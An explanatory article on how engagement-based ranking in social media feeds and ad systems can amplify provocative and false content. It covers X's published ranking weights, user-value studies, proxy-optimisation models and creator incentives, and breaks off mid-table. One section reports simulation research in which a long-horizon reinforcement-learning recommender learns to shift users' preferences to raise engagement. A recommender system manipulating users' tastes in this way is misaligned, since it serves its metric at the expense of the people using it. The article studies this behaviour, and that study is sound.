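# How engagement-optimising feeds and ad-delivery systems amplify harmful and false content

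## How a feed decides what to show

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts, videos and advertisements that a person sees on opening a service such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok or X (Twitter until July 2023). There is far more material than anyone could read, so the service has to choose what to show. Most large services use software to estimate how likely a user is to click, like, reply to, share or keep watching each item, and they put the items with the highest estimates at the top. These interactions are called engagement, and ordering items by a user's predicted engagement is called engagement-based ranking. Advertising systems on the same services also use predictions of who will respond to which advertisements.

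Critics have argued for about a decade that ranking content by engagement spreads falsehood and hostility. This criticism combines four claims: that ranking changes what people see, that it favours falsehood in particular, that it changes what people believe, and that it changes what publishers and politicians produce. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, though people often treat it that way in public debate.

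### Kinds of harmful and false content

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads knowingly, in order to deceive. A fabricated quotation is disinformation when the person who invented it posts it to deceive others, but only misinformation when a reader who believes it passes it on. Researchers mostly count misinformation regardless of motive, because their data rarely show intent.

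Hate speech attacks or degrades people for their ethnicity, religion, nationality, sex, disability or sexual orientation. Legal definitions vary by country, and each platform writes its own definition. Toxic content is a looser category, covering insulting or disrespectful language that is likely to drive other people out of a conversation. Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that many studies have used to score comments, uses roughly this definition. Content can be toxic or false without being both, so a finding about toxicity is weak evidence about misinformation.

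### From newest first to most engaging first

A reverse-chronological feed, the simplest kind, shows posts from followed accounts newest first and needs no prediction. Twitter used one for most of its first decade, then introduced a ranked timeline in 2016. Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, made a ranked view the default by 2009, and reweighted its ranking score towards comments and reshares in 2018. YouTube long recommended videos according to how many clicks they drew, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time, the minutes people spend viewing. TikTok departed furthest from the chronological model, since its main feed draws largely on accounts the user doesn't follow.

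The prediction methods came from online shops and film services. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe an early period when researchers judged a recommender partly by whether people found it useful, trusted it and felt satisfied with it. The Netflix Prize, a contest that opened in 2006, shifted attention to the narrower goal of accurately predicting how a user would rate or interact with an item.

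Advertising explains much of the commercial appeal of optimising for engagement. Most of these services charge users little or nothing and earn their money from advertisers, who pay a price set by auction when an ad appears or someone clicks on it. If a feed carries one ad for every ten posts, a user who scrolls through 100 posts sees ten ads. If a better-fitted feed keeps that user scrolling for 150 posts, they see fifteen. Interaction raises revenue less directly. A reply gives its recipient a reason to come back, a share may bring in another person, and every click adds to the record the company uses to predict who will respond to which ad.

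Advertisers also give platforms a reason not to promote offensive material, because they dislike appearing beside it. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned, AI-assisted walkthrough of X's code, describes a component that rearranges posts after ranking so that ads appear only next to posts the system classes as safe for brands.

### Gathering candidates and predicting reactions

When a person opens the app, the service first cuts an enormous stock of posts down to a shortlist. Twitter called this step "candidate sourcing" when it described its system in 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Posts from followed accounts are easy to find. To find promising posts by strangers, services usually represent every user and every post as a list of numbers learned from past interactions, then look for posts whose numbers match the user's.

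In the classic version that De Pasquale and colleagues set out, user u has a vector p_u, item i has a vector q_i, and each vector typically holds between 20 and 100 numbers. The match is their inner product:

s(u,i) = p_u · q_i

The system scores a video for a user by multiplying the matching entries in their vectors and adding the results. With only two numbers per vector, a user at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74 with a video at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with a video at (0.1, 0.9), so the first video is more likely to reach the shortlist. The system derives these numbers from records of who watched what, so nobody has to label the first number as comedy, for example.

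A more elaborate model then estimates the probability of each kind of interaction with each shortlisted post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's model predicted ten kinds in April 2023, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The paper also cites a December 2021 report that TikTok predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. Such systems treat interactions as revealed preferences, or signs that a person wants to see that sort of content.

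The models learn from logs of earlier behaviour. People can only interact with what the service has already shown them, so a missing click may mean that the user was not interested or never saw the item. De Pasquale and colleagues call this exposure bias. Because what the service shows now shapes its future training data, small distortions can compound.

### The weighted score

At this point each candidate post has a set of probabilities, and the feed needs a single order. The standard solution is a weighted sum:

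score = w1·p1 + w2·p2 + … + wn·pn

Here n is the number of kinds of interaction, p1 is the predicted probability, between 0 and 1, that this user will perform the first kind (a like, for instance) on this post, and w1 is the weight the company gives it. Likewise, p2 and w2 are the probability and weight for the second kind, and so on. The model predicts the probabilities separately for each pair of user and post, while people at the company choose the weights. A weight may be negative, so that a post loses points if the user seems likely to report or hide it.

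Twitter published its recommendation weights in 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists them by variable name: 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet (now a repost), 13.5 for a reply and 12.0 for a click through to a profile that the system counts as "good". The following example compares two posts using invented probabilities for likes, reposts and replies, and ignores all other interactions.

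| Interaction | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.005 | 0.0675 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| **Score** | | | **0.1275** | | **0.595** |

The user is twice as likely to like post A as post B, so a feed that ranked by likes alone would put A first. Under the 2023 weights, B scores more than four times as high as A, and about nine tenths of B's score comes from the expected replies. The score does not depend on the content of those replies, so a furious correction counts as much as a thank-you.

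Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist quoted by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), gave a different weight, equating one reply with 27 retweets. By the figures above, a reply is worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets. Allen may have mixed up the units or read an earlier version of the file, which Twitter later replaced. In either case, replies counted far more than likes. CSMaP's larger complaint was that the 2023 release lacked key parameters, feature sets and the data, so outsiders could read the code but not reproduce the system's results.

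### Filters and live tests

Filtering removes posts that should not appear whatever their score, such as duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. Most rules about harmful content also apply at this step. The weighted sum has no term for whether a post is true, and it accounts for harm only through the chance that the viewer will report or hide the post. For other harmful content, filtering relies on a separate set of labels. On X, these cover spam, malicious links, graphic violence, abuse, incitement to hatred and breaches of the rules on civic integrity, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab.

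X applies stricter rules to posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. By JOPR's count, following the author removes 26 checks. The reasoning is that a spam detector tuned to catch as much spam as possible will also flag posts that aren't spam, and such a mistake is worse when the user has chosen to follow the author. So a labelled post can disappear from recommendations while the author's followers still see it.

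Companies test changes to their feeds on live users. In an A/B test, engineers randomly assign some users to a new version of the ranking, leave others on the old one, and compare the groups on measures such as time spent or the share of people who return. Milli and colleagues note that platforms use such tests to find the versions that keep users coming back. They also cite randomised experiments at Twitter in which people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with the reverse-chronological one. These experiments are solid evidence about time spent, but a test of this kind can only detect effects on what the company measures, among the people in the trial, while the trial lasts.

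### What X's code shows now

X is the only major social network that has published substantial parts of its ranking code, which is why so much public knowledge about weights concerns one company. X described the overall design in its January 2026 release, saying that the system combines posts from followed accounts with posts found elsewhere and ranks both using a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, adapted from its sister company's chatbot Grok. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought that the code did not offer the kind of openness they could use.

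A much fuller release followed on 13 August 2026, and this one included working weights. Antipov lists them:

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

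With these numbers, post A from the earlier example scores 0.085 and post B scores 0.255. Replies count for less than they did in 2023, but B still scores much higher than A.

The weights multiply the probability that this viewer will take an action, not the number of actions already taken, and the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. X added this explanation to the code the day after users began telling each other that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure they got by dividing the report weight (−234) by the like weight (0.5). If a viewer has a 0.05 chance of liking a post and a 0.00005 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 points and the report subtracts about 0.012. The penalty dominates only when a viewer is unusually likely to report the post. If post B's report probability is 0.001, it loses 0.234 points, which drops its score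 to 0.021 and puts it below A.

The system makes several adjustments after adding up the scores. JOPR describes a system that gathers a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows 35, keeping the rest in reserve in case visibility checks remove some. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep only 75 per cent of their score, as do replies and reposts by followed accounts. When an author has several posts, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third keeps about 44 per cent, and none keeps less than 25 per cent. The system may move a post by a little-known author up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place to learn how people react to it. It also spreads out similar posts.

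In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger), and that the company had known that angry replies led people to see more of it. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports his account. To reduce ragebait, X gave expected replies more weight when the post comes from a friend. Bier called this a 15x boost, but in JOPR's reading of the code, X adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5 when two users follow each other, which makes the weight four times its usual value. By Bier's own account, ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude.

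The settings keep changing. Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reported in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by late autumn 2026 the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight of "not interested" had changed to −55.72. He also found labels for posts that fish for replies, with a note that predicted replies to such posts should not count towards their ranking, but he could not confirm that X had switched the rule on.

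Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying spammers would exploit them. The published code also comes with synthetic data instead of users' real records. Outsiders can therefore read the weights but cannot work out the score that any actual post received.

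X's ranking increasingly uses viewing time as well. The August code gave 0.004 points for each second the model predicted a viewer would spend on a post, so 125 predicted seconds added as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a model that predicts viewing time more accurately and another that looks for posts people read to the end, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. X has not disclosed how much influence either will have. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that longer visits let X show more advertisements, but says nothing in the announcement shows that this is the motive. An analysis by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had counted it in Twitter's favour that the formula in the 2023 code appeared to ignore pauses while scrolling, because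 that signal rewards trashy posts that people cannot help staring at, even if they would never share them.

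## Why engagement can diverge from what users value

Defenders of engagement-based ranking argue that it gives people what they want. They reason that people interact with the posts they want to see, so predicted interaction measures how much a post is worth to them, and a feed that maximises it serves them. This argument relies on revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, rather than stated preferences, which are what people report when asked. It concerns user welfare, meaning how well off users are by their own considered judgement, so even if it succeeded, it would leave out anyone harmed by a post they never saw.

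Some evidence supports the defenders of engagement optimisation. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, recommended one news article to each of 6,488 people, chosen either at random or by a model that predicted what they would want to read. People who got a personalised recommendation gave more favourable answers on every measure, including whether the article had left them better off. On Twitter, Milli and colleagues found that users slightly preferred the tweets in their engagement-ranked timeline to those in a chronological one, although they were less likely to prefer the political tweets that the engagement ranking selected.

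Interaction is therefore evidence of what people want, and few critics deny this. They object that people also interact for other reasons, such as being annoyed by a post or finding it hard to stop scrolling, and that a system optimising for total interaction may show people more posts that annoy them or keep them scrolling.

### Reasons for interacting

People can click on or reply to a post without wanting to see more like it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for this gap between engagement and what users value among 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants reported how strongly they held each of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme. They also installed a browser extension that recorded posts from the accounts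 they followed and from the "For You" feed that X ranked for them. A language model labelled the values each post expressed.

The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the order in which those values appeared in the person's likes, reposts, replies and feed. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The other averages were as follows:

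| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the For You feed favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Users' likes and reposts reflected their values, but their replies barely did. The For You feed tended to select posts expressing values that users held less strongly, even from accounts they followed. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend them, the ranking system treats those replies as a strong sign of interest, and the feed then shows them more such posts.

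The evidence for this loop is much thinner than the evidence for the mismatch. The data on personal engagement cover 149 people and 961 interactions, of which about 65 (6.8 per cent) were replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Their replication again found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.20) but a very slight match for Republicans (0.04). X has also changed how it weights replies since 2024.

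*How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a summary of the paper by the researchers' own university, Stanford, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This goes further than the paper and doesn't fit its results for likes and reposts. A mismatch between a feed and its users' values also doesn't prove that users are worse off, since some people enjoy arguing with opponents or think they ought to hear from them. Ziv Epstein, the paper's lead author, told 404 Media that feeds matched to people's values could become echo chambers (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

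Curiosity is another reason to interact. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, the extension stopped a randomly selected group of them from seeing any post or comment that a classifier predicted at least 20 per cent of readers would find toxic.

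According to a co-author's account in ProMarket, the treated group spent about 9 per cent less time on Facebook each day and saw fewer advertisements there. Across all three platforms, an index of engagement fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. Users spent more time on services that the extension didn't cover, such as Reddit, and their own posts became less toxic. Because the researchers assigned people at random, this is good evidence that toxic content holds attention, but it doesn't show whether people were better off for having seen that content.

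The same team ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much participants would want to be paid for a future task reading similar posts, reasoning that people charge more for unpleasant work. By this measure, some toxic posts lowered welfare and others did not. A feed that counted each click as a sign of value would have credited both kinds equally.

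Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick emotional reactions will tend to dominate the data that ranking systems learn from. People react quickly far more often than they deliberate, and their quick reactions are more alike and so easier to predict. The argument is conceptual, and Lerman does not measure the size of the bias on any platform.

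### Two selves, one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of social media built around the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips while hoping that somebody will take it away. A host who refills the bowl has mistaken what the guest does for what the guest wants. The model assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but that it can observe only their behaviour. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading users, and would remain even if the platform sold no advertisements.

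In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay, and it also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Three numbers describe the content:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested. The unit is the value of spending the same time elsewhere, so an item with v = 3 is worth three times the alternative.
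- q is the span, the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the moreishness, the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self.

A visit has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − 1 from each, after subtracting what the time was worth elsewhere. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self and each costs one unit of lost time. The expected length of a visit, T, and its expected net value to the user, S, are therefore:

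T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The table applies these formulas to four invented kinds of content.

| Content | v | q | p | Items per visit | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 3 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
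| Padded out | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

All three changes double the length of a visit. One doubles the visit's value to the user and the other two halve it, but an A/B test that measured only session length would show the same improvement for all three. The padded case resembles a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is strictly worse for users than the best available content, it is either more moreish than the best content or has a longer span and a lower value per item.

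The model also accounts for people who use a service heavily and then delete their accounts. Suppose the platform starts from the first row and keeps making its content more moreish. Each visit grows from 5 items towards 15, which improves the company's main measure, while the visit's net value falls from 10 towards zero. Just after the net value passes zero, at a p of about 0.91, the reflective self stops opening the app and engagement drops to nothing.

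In this model, making content more moreish can raise both engagement and welfare at first, before the two diverge, if the items that are hardest to put down are also more enjoyable. And if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare. The defence of engagement ranking therefore depends on what the content is like, and a platform can't work that out from session lengths alone. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at how many people choose to come back, since the reflective self makes that decision, and using satisfaction surveys to check whether longer visits leave people happier.

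The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, and counts everything after the reflective self has had enough as a pure loss. A defender of engagement ranking can dispute this. Someone who meant to go to bed at ten and watched comedy clips until midnight may regret it the next morning, but they still enjoyed the clips.

### Optimising a flawed measure

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers or users care about. The harm a flawed proxy causes depends on what it rewards by mistake and how hard the system optimises it.

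Suppose that every post has a value V to the user and a level of provocation A. Across all posts, V and A are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Provocation draws twice as much interaction as value does, so engagement is

E = V + 2A

Provocation also lowers the user's welfare, which is

W = V − A

The variance of E is 5, of which V contributes 1 and 2A contributes 4. For a post with engagement E, the expected value is therefore E/5 and the expected provocation is 2E/5. About one post in eighty reaches E = 5, where the averages are V = 1, A = 2 and W = −1. At E = 10, the averages are V = 2, A = 4 and W = −2. The most engaging posts are more valuable than average, as the defence of engagement ranking implies, but their provocation exceeds the average by twice as much, so the user becomes worse off as the system selects harder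 for engagement.

The result depends on how much provocation harms users. If each unit of provocation lowers a user's welfare by c units, a post's expected welfare is E(1 − 2c)/5, so selecting for engagement helps users when c is below 0.5 and harms them when it is above. For example, if W = V − 0.25A, a post with E = 5 has an expected welfare of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Changing the weights can also reverse the result. With the original value of c = 1, ranking posts by V + 0.5A would make users better off, because expected welfare would be 0.4 times the score.

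Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the example, E measures both value and provocation, and selecting for it brings in more provocation than value. The version with c = 0.25 shows that a distorted target can still be better than none. One response is to optimise less aggressively, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier papers on this approach.

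A proxy can also help at first and do harm later, which the formula for E can't show because its effect on welfare always runs in one direction. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this pattern, with a feed as one example. The feed's designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can sum to at most 100. The designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being.

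Suppose a chronological feed starts with revenue and quality each at 1 and diversity and well-being each at 7. These invented values satisfy the limit and give a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, all four quantities reach 5 and utility rises to 20. The proxy can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start. A company that evaluated the new ranking when all four quantities were at 5 would have correctly concluded that it was an improvement.

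Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if a proxy omits something people care about and the optimisation converges, the omitted quantity ends up at its minimum. They also show that the loss of utility has no limit if, roughly, no amount of one thing can make up for ever-greater losses of another and the omitted quantity can fall far enough. Real feeds meet these assumptions only in part, because no company optimises one fixed formula forever. X, for example, has changed its weights several times. The same paper shows that a designer who keeps revising the proxy as conditions change can, at least in theory, keep benefiting from it.

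### Changing what people want

A feed can influence users' tastes, so high engagement may mean that users have come to want what the feed supplies. The defence of engagement ranking assumes instead that preferences exist before the feed does. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that systems built to maximise engagement over a long period have an incentive to shift users' preferences. Some tastes are easier to satisfy, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people who hold them respond more strongly. A system can get more engagement over time by moving users towards those tastes, and it can learn to do so without anyone at the company intending it.

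The researchers tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. One recommender maximised immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning to find, by trial and error, which recommendations raised engagement over time. The long-term recommender drew more engagement, scoring 7.49 against 5.71, by pushing users far from their original tastes and into one narrow region. When the researchers scored the recommendations by users' original tastes, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the short-term one got 1.99. The short-term recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

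People's tastes also change for good reasons, so freezing them would be no improvement. Carroll and colleagues therefore roughly approximated natural change by estimating how tastes would develop if the feed showed random items. They trained a recommender that lost points for serving content that didn't suit users' original tastes or the tastes estimated from the random feed. Its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score by users' original tastes rose to 6.21.

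These experiments show that the incentive can lead a system to shift users' preferences, but they do not establish that this happens on any existing platform. The researchers built the simulation so that shifting preferences would improve a long-term optimiser's results, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. Real users also have beliefs and commitments that the simulated users lacked.

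### Asking people instead

If behaviour is a poor guide to what people want, an alternative is to ask them. Before their main experiment, Khambatta and colleagues asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of a set of articles and how much they would "ideally" want to read it, then trained one model on each kind of answer. In the main experiment, the two models disagreed for 2,504 of the participants who received a personalised recommendation. Among these, 52 per cent chose to read the recommended article when it matched their predicted actual preference, and 40 per cent when it matched their predicted ideal preference.

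People shown articles that matched their actual preferences clicked more and also enjoyed the articles more, rating them 4.02 out of 7, against 3.52 among people shown "ideal" articles. But the "ideal" group felt better off afterwards (3.91 against 3.20) and were more likely to think their time well spent (4.26 against 3.87). They also said they would pay more for the service and were slightly more inclined to use it again. Which group did better depends on how much enjoyment counts relative to feeling better off.

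Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that surveys are biased too. People like to give respectable answers, especially when asked what they would "ideally" read. The model trained on those answers was more likely to recommend personal finance tips than a paternity scandal, and readers may feel obliged to say the finance tips did some good. Nobody in the experiment had to pay for the service or return to it. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't, and even large platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that some users may prefer divisive or hostile posts even after reflection.

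An experiment published in July 2026 strengthens this reply. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments from randomly selected users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, and followed 664 people in all. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations in the treated group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of non-toxic content from another group had no such effect, so having less content in the feed is unlikely to explain the result.

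The treated users also reported more loneliness. The harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and almost absent among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than personal ties. The researchers' explanation is that hiding rude posts also hid what friends and political allies were arguing about. The study is a working paper with a modest sample, and its symptom questionnaires are self-reports too. But it is direct evidence against the assumption that posts that engage people by being unpleasant must leave them worse off.

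## How rewarding engagement changes what gets produced

A feed could satisfy all its users and still do harm. Suppose a false story about a vaccine reaches 1,000 parents, who find it gripping and would say on reflection that they were glad they read it. Some of them then leave their children unvaccinated, and babies too young for the vaccine catch the disease. The babies' families may never have opened the app, so no click, reply or survey answer reflects what happened to them.

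Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in a decision. If each parent in the example gains 1 unit of welfare, users are 1,000 units better off. But if the platform also gains 200 units from advertising and five families lose 500 units each, society as a whole is 1,300 units worse off, because social welfare counts everyone affected, not only users.

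Better measures of what users want therefore can't fully fix a feed. A platform that ranked posts by people's ideal preferences, as in the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, might save users from an evening of scrolling they would regret, but it would still show them a harmful post that they sincerely valued. That post might harm other people, such as voters who end up with a worse government or members of a minority whose neighbours have read that they are dangerous, as in Myanmar.

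People who favour free markets can accept this argument. Mike Salem, a political analyst who opposes social media bans and distrusts state control of speech, makes it in an essay for *Economic Affairs*. A platform collects the advertising revenue from a misleading post while other people bear part of the cost, so its interests can differ from society's. He adds that political disagreement is not itself a market failure, and that officials may be bad at deciding which opinions deserve prominence. He also doubts that dissatisfied users can put pressure on a platform by leaving, since they would lose touch with friends and audiences. People harmed by posts on a service they don't use have no way to apply that pressure, because they have no account to close.

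### A minority that ranks for everyone

Users also affect one another through the ranking. When a feed uses likes and shares to rank posts, a person who likes a post changes what strangers see, and some people like and share far more than others. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) model the consequences mathematically in *Ranking for engagement*.

People in the model want to know a single unknown quantity θ, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user has an opinion x and each news item makes a claim y. Both follow normal distributions centred on θ, so opinions and news are right on average, and errors in either direction are equally common. Users arrive one at a time, and each visit has four steps:

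1. The user sees the items in order of popularity, but can tell only which side of the debate each one supports. Most users prefer items from their own side.
2. The user clicks on one item. Items near the top are more likely to get the click, and a parameter β, between 1 and 2, sets the strength of this effect.
3. After reading the item, the user may "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. Only active users do this, and only when the item's claim is within half a standard deviation of their own opinion.
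4. The platform adds 1 to the item's popularity for the click and a further η for any highlight, then sorts the list again for the next user.

The results depend mainly on who is active. In the simplest version, the probability that a user with opinion x is active is

p(x) = 1 − exp(−½((x − θ)/σ)²)

where σ is the standard deviation of users' opinions. People in the middle almost never highlight anything, and people at the extremes nearly always do when they find something they agree with. Germano and colleagues took this pattern from data. In a 2015 study of more than 10 million American Facebook users by Bakshy and colleagues, shares of political news clustered towards the ideological extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment did not.

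The table shows the simplest version for users who don't mind which side they click on. Distances are in standard deviations of users' opinions, and the last three columns give the average popularity an item gains per click.

| Distance from the truth | Users with this view who are active | Readers who highlight the item | η = 0 | η = 20 | η = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
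| 1 | 39% | 8.4% | 1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 86% | 4.9% | 1 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.6% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

When highlights carry no weight, every click adds the same amount to an item's popularity, and accurate items do as well as any others. When the weight on highlights, η, is 100, an item one standard deviation from the truth gains nearly four times as much popularity per click as an accurate one. It rises up the list, and moderate users who would never have shared it see it first. The most extreme items gain little, because few people agree with them closely enough to highlight them. As η grows, the distribution of clicks therefore shifts from one peak around the truth towards two peaks, one on either side, which Germano and colleagues call crowding out the truth.

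They measure misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the items people click on, and polarisation as the gap between what the two sides click on. They prove that raising η increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation together if news items are no more widely spread than opinions and an item's average rank falls roughly linearly as its popularity rises. A platform that cares only about engagement would set η as high as possible, while a regulator that cares only about reducing misinformation and polarisation would set it near zero.

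In Germano and colleagues' simulations, moving η from 0 to 100 raised misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. These figures are probably too large for the published model. They also appear in the 2025 working paper, where each place up the list multiplied the chance of a click by β. In the published formula, going from the bottom of the list to the top less than doubles that chance, which could raise misinformation only to about 2.9. Misinformation and polarisation increase with η in either case.

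The effect depends on who is active. If people with moderate views were as likely to highlight as everyone else, accurate items would collect the most highlights, because more users hold opinions close to the truth. Raising η would then reduce both misinformation and polarisation. Germano and colleagues think this describes restaurant reviews, film recommendations and the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people shared practical information before the subject became partisan. In these cases the externality is positive, because one person's like helps strangers find something useful. They also quote the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues that journalism and science have their own ways of judging quality, and that social media ranking replaces those ways with a logic that suits only entertainment.

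The model also places the truth midway between the two sides, so an item further from the centre is always less accurate. On some questions one side is right, and Germano and colleagues acknowledge that their results may change when the truth lies far from the midpoint.

Another parameter, λ, controls personalisation. At λ = 0 everyone sees the same ranking, and at λ = 1 each side sees a ranking based only on its own clicks and highlights. Raising λ increases engagement and polarisation but hardly affects misinformation, because users swap inaccurate items from the other side for equally inaccurate items from their own.

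Germano and colleagues suggest correcting the externality by taxing the platform for each highlight, which would not require anyone to judge which posts are true. They argue that a higher tax would lead the platform to choose a lower η. In the model as written, however, the effect would be all or nothing. Each user clicks on exactly one item, so total clicks never change, and the platform's profit varies only with the number of highlights. If a highlight is worth 1 to the platform, a tax of 0.5 still leaves a gain of 0.5 on each one, so the platform still wants as many as possible. Once the tax exceeds 1, it wants as few as possible. For a gradual effect, the model would need something it leaves out, such as users who click less as the feed gets worse.

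### Writing for the ranking system

Germano and colleagues keep the stock of news fixed in their model, so moderate items lose readers but nobody stops writing them. On real platforms, authors can see how many people each post reached, and many depend on that reach for income or influence. For example, Macedonian websites published invented stories about the 2016 American election to earn advertising money.

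An author can change format a great deal to win engagement without lowering her standards of accuracy. The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend* describes how a writer on disinformation learned video editing and graphic design, tried out trending audio and split screens, and gave up evenings with her family to post reaction videos quickly. She refused to write clickbait headlines or post claims she couldn't support. One video took her hours and drew 788 views, when she normally got a few thousand. This is one writer's experience, so it can't establish a general effect.

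Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for engagement by investing in quality, in tricks such as clickbait, or in both. They find that in equilibrium (when no creator can do better by changing strategy), posts with more tricks also tend to have higher quality. Data from Twitter showed the same correlation.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Every article is worth 1 to its reader before the publisher adds quality Q and tricks T. Tricks attract attention but annoy people, so the article's value becomes 1 + Q − T, and readers leave if this is negative. The feed ranks articles by Q + T. A unit of quality costs the publisher 3 and a unit of tricks costs 1, and competition forces publishers to spend their whole budgets on getting the highest score they can.

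| Situation | Quality | Tricks | Value to reader |
|---|---|---|---|
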